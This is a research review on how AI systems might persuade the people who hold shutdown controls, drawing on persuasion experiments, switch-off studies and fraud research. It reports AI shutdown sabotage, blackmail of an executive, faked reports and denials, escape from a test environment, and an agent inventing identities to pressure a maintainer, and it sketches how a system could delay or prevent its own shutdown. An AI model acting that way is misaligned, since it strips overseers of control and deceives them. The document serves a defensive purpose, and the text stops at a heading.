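# Protecting AI shutdown controls from persuasion of the people who hold them

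## Who can switch off an AI system, and what persuading them means

A shutdown control is the arrangement by which people stop a running AI system or keep a stopped one from starting again. Most current controls include at least one person who has to decide whether to use them, and other parties can influence that decision. Shutdown authority is the recognised power to stop a system or refuse to let it restart, and a holder is a person who has that authority, alone or with others. A persuader is anyone who tries to change a holder's decision. Here that mainly means the AI system itself, though it may also be a person acting through it. Almost no research has studied holders directly, so the evidence on how to protect them comes from neighbouring fields, mainly research on fraud victims and the programs that organisations run against betrayal by their own staff.

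### The parts of a shutdown control

In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Perez (2026) argues that stopping a machine is an institutional practice and that the button is only one part of it. He distinguishes four dimensions: the technical means (what people can halt, at what point, how fast and with what side effects), the authority to use it, the trigger (the evidence that justifies a stop), and whose knowledge counts when people order, check or dispute a stop. He treats restarting separately and says that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect it. A slightly different list is useful for studying persuasion: a technical means, a person with authority, a trigger, and a rule for restarting. Whose knowledge counts then becomes a question about the trigger and the restart rule, and it is a pressing one if the system under suspicion has more information than the people it is talking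 to.

People often fail to use a stop control even when it works and they have a clear right to use it. Perez recounts an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when an escalator trapped a man by his clothing. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and the man died ten days later. Trained professionals with an explicit duty to act can do little better. Airline pilots must abandon a landing when the approach becomes unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of such approaches, according to Flight Safety Foundation figures that Perez cites. Nobody was arguing against action in either case, so a persuader who wants the holder of an AI shutdown control to do nothing is encouraging what people often do anyway.

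Most work on AI systems that resist shutdown concerns the technical means of stopping them. In one set of experiments that Perez cites, some frontier models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. He concludes that shutdown has to rely on controls that the system cannot alter, disable or get around. If an operator has such controls, the system's remaining way to avoid shutdown is to influence the people who decide, either by talking to them or by tampering with the evidence they look at.

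### Who holds the authority now

OpenAI has described its internal procedure in some detail, largely because of an accident in July 2026, when a group of its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

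In a letter on 2 September, OpenAI gave members of Congress much the same account. The Next Web (2026) reported that researchers and security engineers receive the alerts and have 30 minutes to rule out a false positive. OpenAI also wrote that engineers were building "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The company did not send its logs, so outsiders know the procedure mainly from its own description. Greg Casar, one of the representatives who had asked for information, called OpenAI's unwillingness to provide it "deeply concerning".

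The 30-minute rule lets several teams of technical staff pause the run without approval from an executive or regulator. A team that is unsure whether something is wrong should stop the run. If the staff follow this rule, a persuader who wants the run to continue has to make them certain that nothing is wrong, because doubt would lead them to stop.

The actual response to an alert can differ greatly from the one such a rule requires. On 20 September, an agent in training used a gap in network filtering to send questions to a chatbot on the public internet. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the timings from OpenAI's incident report. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two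 and a half hours after the alert. If the alert had the highest priority, the run lasted about five times as long as the August rule allowed. The published timings do not explain the delay and are not evidence of persuasion.

OpenAI has since made the technical means much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs running on its research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how a job must request permission each time it needs more output from the model. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated, and its next request fails. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored permissions that take time to refresh. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off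 or tampers with it, all requests fail until it works again.

The same report adds that monitors can either alert staff or pause a job on their own, depending on the risk. OpenAI's overview of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, includes such stops in a wider scheme that runs from training to public release. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

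The 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitor has decided to shut the system down. If a monitor decides, persuading the engineer on duty gains nothing, so a persuader would have to influence the people who set the monitor's thresholds beforehand or those who approve a restart afterwards. If staff still decide, their deliberation is now by far the slowest step and the one most open to influence.

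The law adds little detail about any of this. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the forty gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. The European Union's AI Act, which is among the more specific, requires in Article 14(4)(e) that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. As Perez points out, the article does not specify who may order the halt, on what evidence and with what expertise, or what happens if the stop comes too late or was a mistake. A company could therefore comply by installing a button and writing a job description for the person who oversees the system, without settling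 these questions.

Perez finds no AI-specific instrument in the United States that grants the power to halt a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced on 23 July 2026, would create such a power. According to the sponsors' announcement, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order emergency action after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. One trigger is what the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. The bill was still in committee in early September. A rival proposal by Senator John Kennedy, which another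 senator blocked that month, would leave the switch with the companies, Stan reports. In California, an order the governor signed on 18 September directs state agencies to push for a frontier-model kill switch and to test it regularly.

Governments have nevertheless stopped a model by other means. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive to bar all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez uses the episode to show how contested the non-technical parts of a stop are. The company could cut access, but it disputed the government's evidence and the process officials had followed. Access later returned in stages, a rare example of a restart under conditions. Full redeployment came on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the weakness the government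 had cited.

Holders of shutdown controls now range from on-call engineers to company leaders and, occasionally, cabinet departments. A system that runs in many places has even more holders. Perez notes that the developer, deployer and data-centre operator can each stop part of such a system, but none can stop all of it. The number of holders a persuader must win over depends on whether one can act alone or several must agree.

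### What a persuader might want

The obvious aim of persuasion is to prevent a shutdown. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the persuader must convince the responders that the alert is false. If staff need positive grounds to stop the system, or if it keeps running unless someone acts, the persuader only has to leave them undecided.

A persuader may seek only to delay a shutdown, which is often easier than preventing it. The persuader can prolong the discussion by offering one more log to read or one more explanation to test, and each request may be sensible in itself. How much the delay matters depends on what the system can do in the meantime. Even half an hour, a short time for a committee, can matter if the system can copy files or send messages thousands of times faster than a person can read them.

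A third possibility is persuading someone to restart a stopped system. The persuader has no deadline and can try again whenever it has access to someone. Some people will also want a restart for honest reasons, since a stopped training run costs money and holds up colleagues' work. Restarts also have the fewest rules, a gap OpenAI has begun to fill on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It describes full safety cases, meaning evidence-based arguments that the risk is acceptable, as an aspiration for now. Such documentation gives reviewers something to check besides their own impressions, but it is also a written argument that a capable system may have helped to write.

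The persuader may also want a shutdown that nobody needs, which could take a rival's service offline or remove a system that was monitoring another. Perez cites a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A person who holds shutdown authority can fall for the same trick. This risk limits how easy designers can make shutdown, because any change that makes justified stops easier also makes unjustified ones easier, and some systems, such as those that run a chemical plant or a power grid, are dangerous to stop abruptly.

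### Kinds of influence

A persuader's methods matter as much as the aim, because a safeguard that works against lies may do nothing against bribes. Suppose an engineer has 25 minutes left to judge an alert about an unexplained network connection.

- Rational persuasion gives the engineer good reasons. The system points out that the connection was a scheduled backup, the engineer checks this against a record that the system cannot edit, and it is true.
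- Deception plants a false belief. The system writes a fake backup entry into the log and refers the engineer to it.
- Manipulation is the broader category to which deception belongs: influence that works by deceiving people or by bypassing their judgment. It need not involve a lie. The system knows that the engineer was blamed for a false alarm last month, and keeps bringing it up as the deadline nears.
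- Bribery changes what the engineer stands to gain. The system offers to finish an overdue project, or has an accomplice send money.
- Threats change what the engineer stands to lose. The system says that it will publish private messages if the run stops.

Perez cites an experiment in which financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the underlying data and denied it when confronted. In a 2025 Anthropic study, leading models in a simulated company learned that an executive planned to decommission them, and blackmailed him in 79% to 96% of runs. Because the scenarios were artificial and models often suspect they are being tested, these results show that such behaviour is possible but are weak evidence of how common it is.

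Bribes and threats do not change what the engineer believes about the alert. A holder who takes a bribe knows they are doing wrong, and one who gives in to a threat knows they are being coerced, so either could report it. A deceived or manipulated holder does not know there is anything to report, because the decision feels like good judgment. Rational persuasion feels the same, so the two are hard to tell apart. A true statement chosen because it will tire or flatter the listener could be either. One rough test is whether the influence would still work if the holder knew exactly how the persuader had selected and timed it. The backup record passes this test, but the reminder about last month's blame probably does not. A holder in the middle of an alert will seldom know enough about the persuader's methods to apply the test.

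Companies have started to list these risks, but not yet in combination. When OpenAI introduced its Frontier Governance Framework, it said the framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as separate areas. An AI system that persuades people not to shut it down would fall under both.

### Two neighbouring bodies of research

Fraud research studies people who have been deceived, usually into handing over money or passwords, such as victims of investment and romance scams and office workers who click on links in forged emails. It offers evidence on who falls for these deceptions, what makes a message effective and whether warnings help. Insider-threat programs aim to protect organisations from insiders, people with authorised access who could use it, knowingly or not, to harm the organisation. The programs look for warning signs, such as unusual downloads, sudden debts or a grievance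 against an employer, and limit what any one person can do alone. They already have a term, "unwitting insider", for someone who does harm without realising it, for example after being deceived.

The unwitting insider is the closest match to a persuaded holder, but only a loose one. An employee who opens a forged attachment has usually broken a rule or made an identifiable mistake. A holder who reviews an alert, finds the system's explanation convincing and lets the run continue has done what the job involves. The holder may have acted in good faith, with no debts or grievance. Activity logs would show an authorised person making an authorised decision, so monitoring designed to catch people who exceed their authority would detect little.

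Fraud research fits badly for different reasons. Fraud victims mostly lose something of their own, and the loss alerts them that something went wrong. A wrong shutdown decision largely harms other people, so the holder lacks that warning. Many findings about fraud concern members of the public dealing with strangers, while holders are selected professionals who may have worked with the system every day for months and have good reason to trust much of its output. A persuader also does not have to deceive them. Fraud depends on a false claim that investigators can later expose, but a holder may have heard only true statements, selected to lead to one conclusion, which may even have been correct. If the run continues and nothing visible happens, nobody learns whether the holder judged well or gave in to persuasion.

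## How persuasive AI systems are, and what people do when a machine asks not to be switched off

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI system can talk someone trained to hold the shutdown controls out of using them. Researchers have studied persuasion by AI and pleas against shutdown separately. Some have measured how far highly capable AI systems can change people's opinions and behaviour in conversation, mostly about politics or charity, but those systems did not face a shutdown. Others have observed what people do when a simple robot with a few scripted lines pleads to stay on.

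### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who persuade professionally or competitively. The researchers ran four preregistered experiments, meaning that they fixed their plans publicly before collecting data. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

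In three of the experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked by text with either an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, about half the time OpenAI's August rule gives staff to judge an alert. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

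| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions; chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

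The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with eight for the debaters. The debaters included four world champions and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who had opposed a proposal beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated individual effect above the AI average.

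### Why the AI systems won

The debaters got a second chance. Forty-three of them came back for eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own old conversations. They went on to write longer messages with more factual claims in them. Their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. On an analysis that estimates the AI's effect separately for each experiment, its advantage was 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after. (The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling the experiments.)

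Holding the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed worked much better. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took some 95 seconds, while the AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. In the condition with these limits, the AI's estimated advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Hackenburg and colleagues think the amount of information explains this. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and a restricted one about 12, and across the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with the size of the opinion change. The correlation doesn't establish cause, and because the restriction changed length and speed together, the evidence can't show which mattered more. Still, the mechanism is worrying for a holder with half an hour to decide. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is more than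 two a minute, far faster than anyone could check them against a log.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was wrong. This evidence suggests that someone who holds a shutdown control would get little warning from a feeling of being misled.

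The speed result suggests that limiting contact between holders and the system would be only a partial safeguard. The restriction removed the AI's advantage over coached elite debaters, but those debaters still moved opinions by almost ten points, so the restricted AI was still very persuasive.

The AI's advantage over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). The AI kept most of its advantage with people who were well informed by the standards of the British public. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they do not measure how much the better informed resisted persuasion overall. The experiment included no specialists, so it does not show whether their knowledge would reduce the advantage further.

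### From opinions to actions

Because people can change their opinion on a policy without giving anything up, the fourth experiment measured donations. People talked either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts by those who gave.

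This result matters because earlier research had found that an AI's effect on what people think can be unrelated to its effect on what they do. But the test used a £1 windfall and a popular cause. The donors had no duty to keep the money, and giving it away harmed nobody.

Most of the effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with 2,782 of the people from the policy experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero, and the effect on donations had disappeared. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which 53 people changed their moral ratings after short talks with a chatbot instructed to shift them, and the change was larger two weeks later.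 Both findings could be right, since an effect could grow for two weeks and mostly fade within months, but 53 people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Even persuasion that fades is a risk to shutdown controls, because a holder persuaded for only half an hour can make the wrong decision in that time.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which the scammer builds an emotional bond by text message before steering the victim towards a fake investment. For a week, participants chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both were people, but one was an AI agent that added typing errors and delays to its messages and denied being an AI if asked. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About 46% did so for the AI and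 18% for the human.

These percentages come from only 22 people, because ten of the 32 who enrolled dropped out. About ten of the 22 installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. Ten out of 22 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 24% to 68%, and four out of 22 with a rate from 5% to 40%. Every participant received both requests, so the better test compares the people who agreed only to the AI's request with those who agreed only to the human's. On that test, a gap of six people is statistically significant at the usual threshold only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, which cannot be determined from the percentages alone. The partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool from the AI and a puzzle game from the human, and some people may simply have preferred the tool.

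The evidence on trust is firmer. Participants gave the AI higher trust scores than the human, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007), and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training who took part as one of their work duties, so a motivated fraudster might have competed better with the AI. A sample of 22 can establish only what is possible. In this study, an AI passed as a person for seven days with educated adults, recovered from forgetting a participant's name by apologising for being forgetful, and got several participants to do what it asked. An AI posing as a colleague is therefore a realistic worry for holders of shutdown controls.

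### Robots that object to being switched off

The best-known experiment on switching off a protesting machine used a small humanoid robot called Nao. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching …*, had 85 people, nearly all students, spend ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with it. The experimenter, who had left the room, then said over a loudspeaker, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." Nao cried out to about half the participants that it did not want to be switched off and was scared of the dark that would follow, and stayed silent with the rest.

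Thirteen of 43 people left the robot on when it objected to being switched off, compared with 1 of 42 when it stayed silent. Asked why, eight of the 14 who left it on wrote that they had felt sorry for the robot, six that they had not wanted to act against its will, and three that they had been given a free choice.

Most of the others hesitated. On average, people took 10 seconds to switch off the robot when it objected, compared with 4.7 seconds when it was silent. The delay was longest, at 14 seconds, when Nao had been businesslike before it objected. Horstmann and colleagues had expected a chatty, joking robot to be harder to switch off, and suggest that people found an emotional outburst from a purely functional machine more puzzling. AI systems at work are mostly functional too, so a sudden plea from one might at least make the person holding its shutdown control pause.

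An older experiment, reported in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* by Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), had a very different outcome. Participants played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with a robot that had an expressive face. They had read beforehand that they would have to switch it off after the game, and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When they were told to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on. All 38 people whose results were analysed switched it off, although nobody forced or further encouraged them. The robot's behaviour affected only how long they took. They needed 34.5 seconds on average to switch off a robot that had been clever and agreeable in the game, and 11.8 seconds for one that had been neither. Each group had only eight to eleven people, and Bartneck and colleagues urge great care with these averages.

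The obvious difference between the two experiments is that Bartneck's participants were told to switch the robot off, while Horstmann's could choose whether to. The robots, tasks and laboratories also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. It does fit the results of a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, described by Horstmann and colleagues, in which a robot was the victim. Participants showed compassion for the robot, but all of them gave it the maximum electric shock when an experimenter urged them on. If the pattern holds, a plea has most of its effect when switching off is optional, and people who hold shutdown controls should be less swayed by one when their procedure states that they must stop the system under given conditions.

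These robots only appealed to pity, but a modern system could give reasons. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) defines "shutdown avoidance" for judging a model's replies to someone considering switching off or replacing an AI system. The objections it lists are risks in the transition, money already spent, lost institutional memory and users who have come to depend on the system. A conscientious engineer might raise any of these. The person holding the shutdown controls can easily recognise pity for a machine and set it aside, but would be doing the job badly if they ignored such practical points.

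How people respond to objections of that kind is unknown. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the switch-off experiments with a language model that can argue its case.

### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

The closest evidence with language models concerns a smaller decision, ending a chat. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined six popular apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. They had a language model play the user in 200 chats per app, exchanging four messages with the chatbot and then saying goodbye. Across five of the apps, the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving in 37.4% of its replies to the goodbye, for instance by complaining that it was too soon to leave or by pretending to grab the user's arm. The sixth, a mental wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

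To test whether a chatbot's reply to a goodbye can make people stay longer, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye and then leave whenever they liked. After a polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. When the chatbot wrote that it existed only for them and needed them, they stayed for 42 seconds. They stayed longest, for 98 seconds, when the chatbot didn't plead but accepted the goodbye and added that it wanted to say one more thing first.

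Few of those who stayed had changed their minds. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which someone had answered the manipulative message, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many kept replying out of politeness, others were curious, and some were angry and wanted to tell the chatbot off. Enjoyment played no measurable part in keeping people in the conversation.

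An extra 82 seconds would not delay a shutdown by much, but the message that gained that time closely resembles the offer of one more log to read. People also seem to resent this kind of message least. When De Freitas and colleagues showed the same messages to another 1,137 people, the needy and coercive ones made them far more inclined to abandon the app and warn others about it. The promise of one more thing did not have this effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

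### An attempt on a real gatekeeper

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an attempt by an AI agent to persuade someone outside a persuasion experiment. In July 2026 AISI was testing how well several models could solve a hacking exercise. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to place harmful code in a public software project, which required the maintainer's approval. The agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. AISI's security team noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July and stopped all the test runs within an hour. It later found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, almost all of them by the same model.

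AISI cautions that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the test conditions differed from those of public use. In some runs a faulty instruction led the agent to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution, but in others it behaved the same way when it had everything it needed. AISI cannot yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere. It found no evidence of resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

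The maintainer's refusal is encouraging because someone with real authority faced a real attempt. But it is a single case, and the maintainer's position was easier than that of many people who hold shutdown controls. The harmful code could get in only if the maintainer acted, so hesitation and doubt kept it out, but the same reactions help keep a system running when it runs until somebody stops it.

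The agent was trying to finish a task and had no shutdown to prevent. How well a system would persuade the people who control it is currently a matter of judgement. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) surveyed eight researchers for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. The researchers' estimates of how effective such persuasion would be differed sharply.

### How holders differ from the people in these studies

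Apart from the maintainer, everyone described so far was a volunteer in a study, and almost none of them had anything to lose. They differ from trained holders in at least four ways, some of which suggest that trained holders would be harder to persuade and others that they would be easier.

- **Stakes.** The participants risked an opinion, a £1 bonus or the feelings of a laboratory robot. A holder's mistake can cost far more in either direction. High stakes should make people more careful. They also hand the persuader better material, because the costs of stopping are real and a truthful system can cite them.
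- **Expertise.** Holders know far more about their system than a typical survey participant knows about British policy, and an alert often has a true explanation that someone can check, which a policy dispute may not. On the other hand, the system may know more than the holder about its own activity, and that is exactly what the two would be discussing. Holders will usually know that they are dealing with an AI, as most of these participants did not. Hackenburg and colleagues point to research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.
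- **Duty.** No participant had to answer for the decision afterwards. The robot experiments give some reason to think that a clear duty to switch off protects people against pleading. They give no reason to think that it protects them against a plausible argument that the conditions for switching off have not been met, since a holder who accepts that argument will believe that they are doing their duty.
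- **Length of contact.** The participants spent about ten minutes with a robot, about a quarter of an hour with a chatbot or, at most, a week with a false friend. De Freitas and colleagues found that the "one more thing" message worked equally well after 5 and after 15 minutes of conversation, but that range is much too short to settle what a holder's months of daily work with a system would do. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise studied only strangers, and leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect.

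## Which people are most easily persuaded, and whether staff can be screened

If some people resist persuasion much better than others, an organisation could protect its shutdown controls partly by choosing carefully who holds them. Fraud researchers have looked for such differences for more than twenty years by comparing people who fell for a scam, or for a harmless imitation sent by an experimenter, with people who did not. Most of the differences they have found are small, several findings contradict each other, and none identifies a type of person who is safe.

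### The message, experience and disposition

A susceptibility factor is a trait, a circumstance or a feature of a message that makes a person more likely to be persuaded or defrauded. Norris, Brookes and Dowell (2019), in *The Psychology of Internet Fraud Victimisation*, sorted the factors in 34 studies into three groups. Six studies dealt mainly with the message, seven with the person's experience with computers and scams, and 21 with disposition, which includes personality, self-control, mental ability and wellbeing. The studies measured such different things that the reviewers could not calculate average effects, so the review shows whether a factor tends to raise or lower the risk, but seldom by how much.

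Researchers have repeatedly found that people respond more to messages that appear to come from a credible sender or that set a deadline. In one experiment, 321 people at an American university received an email telling them to confirm their password within seven days or lose their account. The deadline made them more likely to respond, while mistakes such as bad grammar, which a capable AI system would not make, made them more wary. However, *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation* (2023), a later review, cites an experiment in which urgency did not change how people processed a phishing email.

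Experience protected people from phishing in some studies but not in others. Among 446 students, those with more experience and training fell for phishing less often, but in an experiment with 113 students, knowledge made no difference. This may be partly because researchers measure knowledge in different ways. According to the 2023 review, people who knew more about phishing looked at emails more closely, while people who only believed they knew a lot could become overconfident and look less closely. Five of the seven studies in this group used only students, who do not represent on-call engineers well.

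Disposition is the most studied factor, but researchers agree about it least. Low self-control is the best-supported predictor, and was associated with more fraud victimization in three surveys of between 922 and 6,201 people. Results for personality conflict. Extraverted students were more likely to respond to phishing in one experiment and less likely in two others. Victims scored lower on conscientiousness in a study of older Canadians, but conscientious students were more likely to answer a phishing email in another study. Norris and colleagues conclude that personality theories explain very little about who responds to online fraud. Gender is no better a predictor. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of 50 human factors in cybersecurity, cites eight studies in which women were more susceptible to phishing and three in which men were.

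### Being targeted and giving in

Many fraud studies count only how often people are defrauded, which depends on both how many fraudulent offers they receive and how likely they are to accept each one. Suppose Anna gets 100 fraudulent offers a year and accepts 1%, while Ben gets ten and accepts 5%. Anna will be defrauded about once a year and Ben about once every two years, so a survey of victims would make Anna look twice as vulnerable, even though Ben is five times as likely to accept any given offer.

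Luka Koning and colleagues at the University of Twente in the Netherlands used a representative national survey to model exposure to fraud and susceptibility to it separately. In *Risk factors for fraud victimization* (2023), they report no clear profile of the people most at risk, apart from low self-control, a non-Western immigrant background and frequent internet use. Knowing about fraud appeared to make people less likely to give in to attempted fraud. Koning's doctoral thesis, *Fraud studies into victimization and prevention*, draws the same lesson from the accounts of victims and people who narrowly escaped.

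The difference between being targeted and being persuaded matters more for people who hold shutdown controls than for the public, because an AI system that works with all the holders can approach every one of them. Anything that only attracts fraudsters, such as spending a lot of time online, then stops mattering. Even low self-control may seem to make people easier to persuade partly because it exposes them to more fraud. *Low Self-Control, Information Disclosure, and the Risk of Online Fraud* describes an American survey of 1,539 people in which those with low self-control were more likely to be targeted. They also disclosed more personal information, and people who had disclosed it were more likely to respond to an offer, so the trait may affect responses only indirectly.

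A newer comparison of victims and non-victims, *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud*, found no significant link between self-control and being a victim after adjusting for other traits. More gullible people had higher odds of being victims (odds ratio 2.57), and people more disposed to seek the truth had lower odds (0.52). These are large effects for this field. But all the confirmed victims were students, and people who have just lost money to a fraudster may well answer questions about gullibility differently than they would have before the fraud.

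### Old age, little education and low intelligence

Many fraud victims are under 60, although people often picture them as old, poorly educated or not very bright. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people aged 60 and over did file more complaints about internet crime in 2025 than any other age group, with 201,266 complaints and $7.7 billion in losses. But that group spans several decades while most of the others span one, and older people often have more savings to lose. In cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans more than any other kind, 72% of the complaints that gave an age came from people under 60.

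Shang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, found no evidence that older people are over-represented among victims of online fraud. Age differences among older people may not matter much either. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* reports a survey of 823 older Americans from households that had recently responded to mail scams. Those in their seventies and eighties reported about as many frauds as those in their sixties.

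The evidence is stronger for mental ability. In one study that Shang and colleagues cite, older people with lower overall cognitive performance tended to be more susceptible to fraud. The correlation was −0.30, so differences in cognition accounted for about 9% of the variation in susceptibility. Cognition may also explain much of the apparent effect of schooling. In *Susceptibility to Scams in Older Black and White Adults*, less educated people were more susceptible, but the association shrank by more than half and lost statistical significance once the researchers took cognition into account. However, *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* reports that among older people with cognitive decline, those who functioned better were more vulnerable.

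Little of this evidence helps in choosing who should hold the shutdown controls. Most of the evidence on cognition comes from retired people, some with early dementia. Holders are working professionals whose employer has already selected them for ability, and a correlation found across a whole population usually weakens in a group whose members all score highly. An AI company would probably learn little from an intelligence test about which of its engineers would be hardest to persuade.

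### Confidence, loneliness and stress

Overconfidence is a more plausible problem among experts. Norris and colleagues review an experiment in which people judged whether emails were genuine, and the most confident were the most likely to be fooled by phishing messages. General self-assurance seems less important. A pilot survey in *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025) found no link between fraud and people's belief in their own ability to cope. The danger may lie specifically in people's belief that they can spot deception, which selecting and training them to resist persuasion could encourage.

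Loneliness is one of the traits more clearly associated with being defrauded. Among the 823 older Americans, each additional point on the loneliness scale was associated with 46% more reported frauds (95% confidence interval 28% to 67%), and people in a fragile financial position reported 30% more than others. Cause and effect are uncertain, because losing money to fraud can also leave someone isolated or poor. More frequent social contact was not clearly protective. All the factors in the analysis together, including gambling and other risky habits, explained 23% of the variation, and everyone in the analysis was already a known scam target.

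In a survey of 11,534 people that Norris and colleagues cite, willingness to make risky investments also predicted victimisation by internet fraud. This trait applies poorly to people who hold shutdown controls, because they don't expect to profit from letting a system run unless someone bribes them. The way fraudsters build trust is more relevant. The FBI describes how they show investors fake profits so that they will pay in more. An AI system that has given a holder accurate answers for months has built the same kind of trust, though honestly.

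The evidence on stressful life events is thin. Norris and colleagues cite a long-running survey of 4,461 people in which depression and unmet social needs were associated with being defrauded in old age. *What is a capable guardian to older fraud victims?* raises the possibility that bereavement, sudden unemployment or financial hardship makes people judge less carefully, but only as a question for future research.

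There is more direct evidence that stress at work makes people easier to persuade. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a study by Wright, Johnson and Kitchens (2023) of why employees remain vulnerable to phishing despite training. Employees were more susceptible when their workgroup was under greater time pressure and when they relied more on the formal IT support service. They were less susceptible when they were central in their network of work colleagues, perhaps because such people know better what a normal request looks like or find it easier to ask someone. This study matches the situation of people who hold shutdown controls more closely than any survey of pensioners does, and none of its three factors is a personality trait.

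### Whether careful thinking protects

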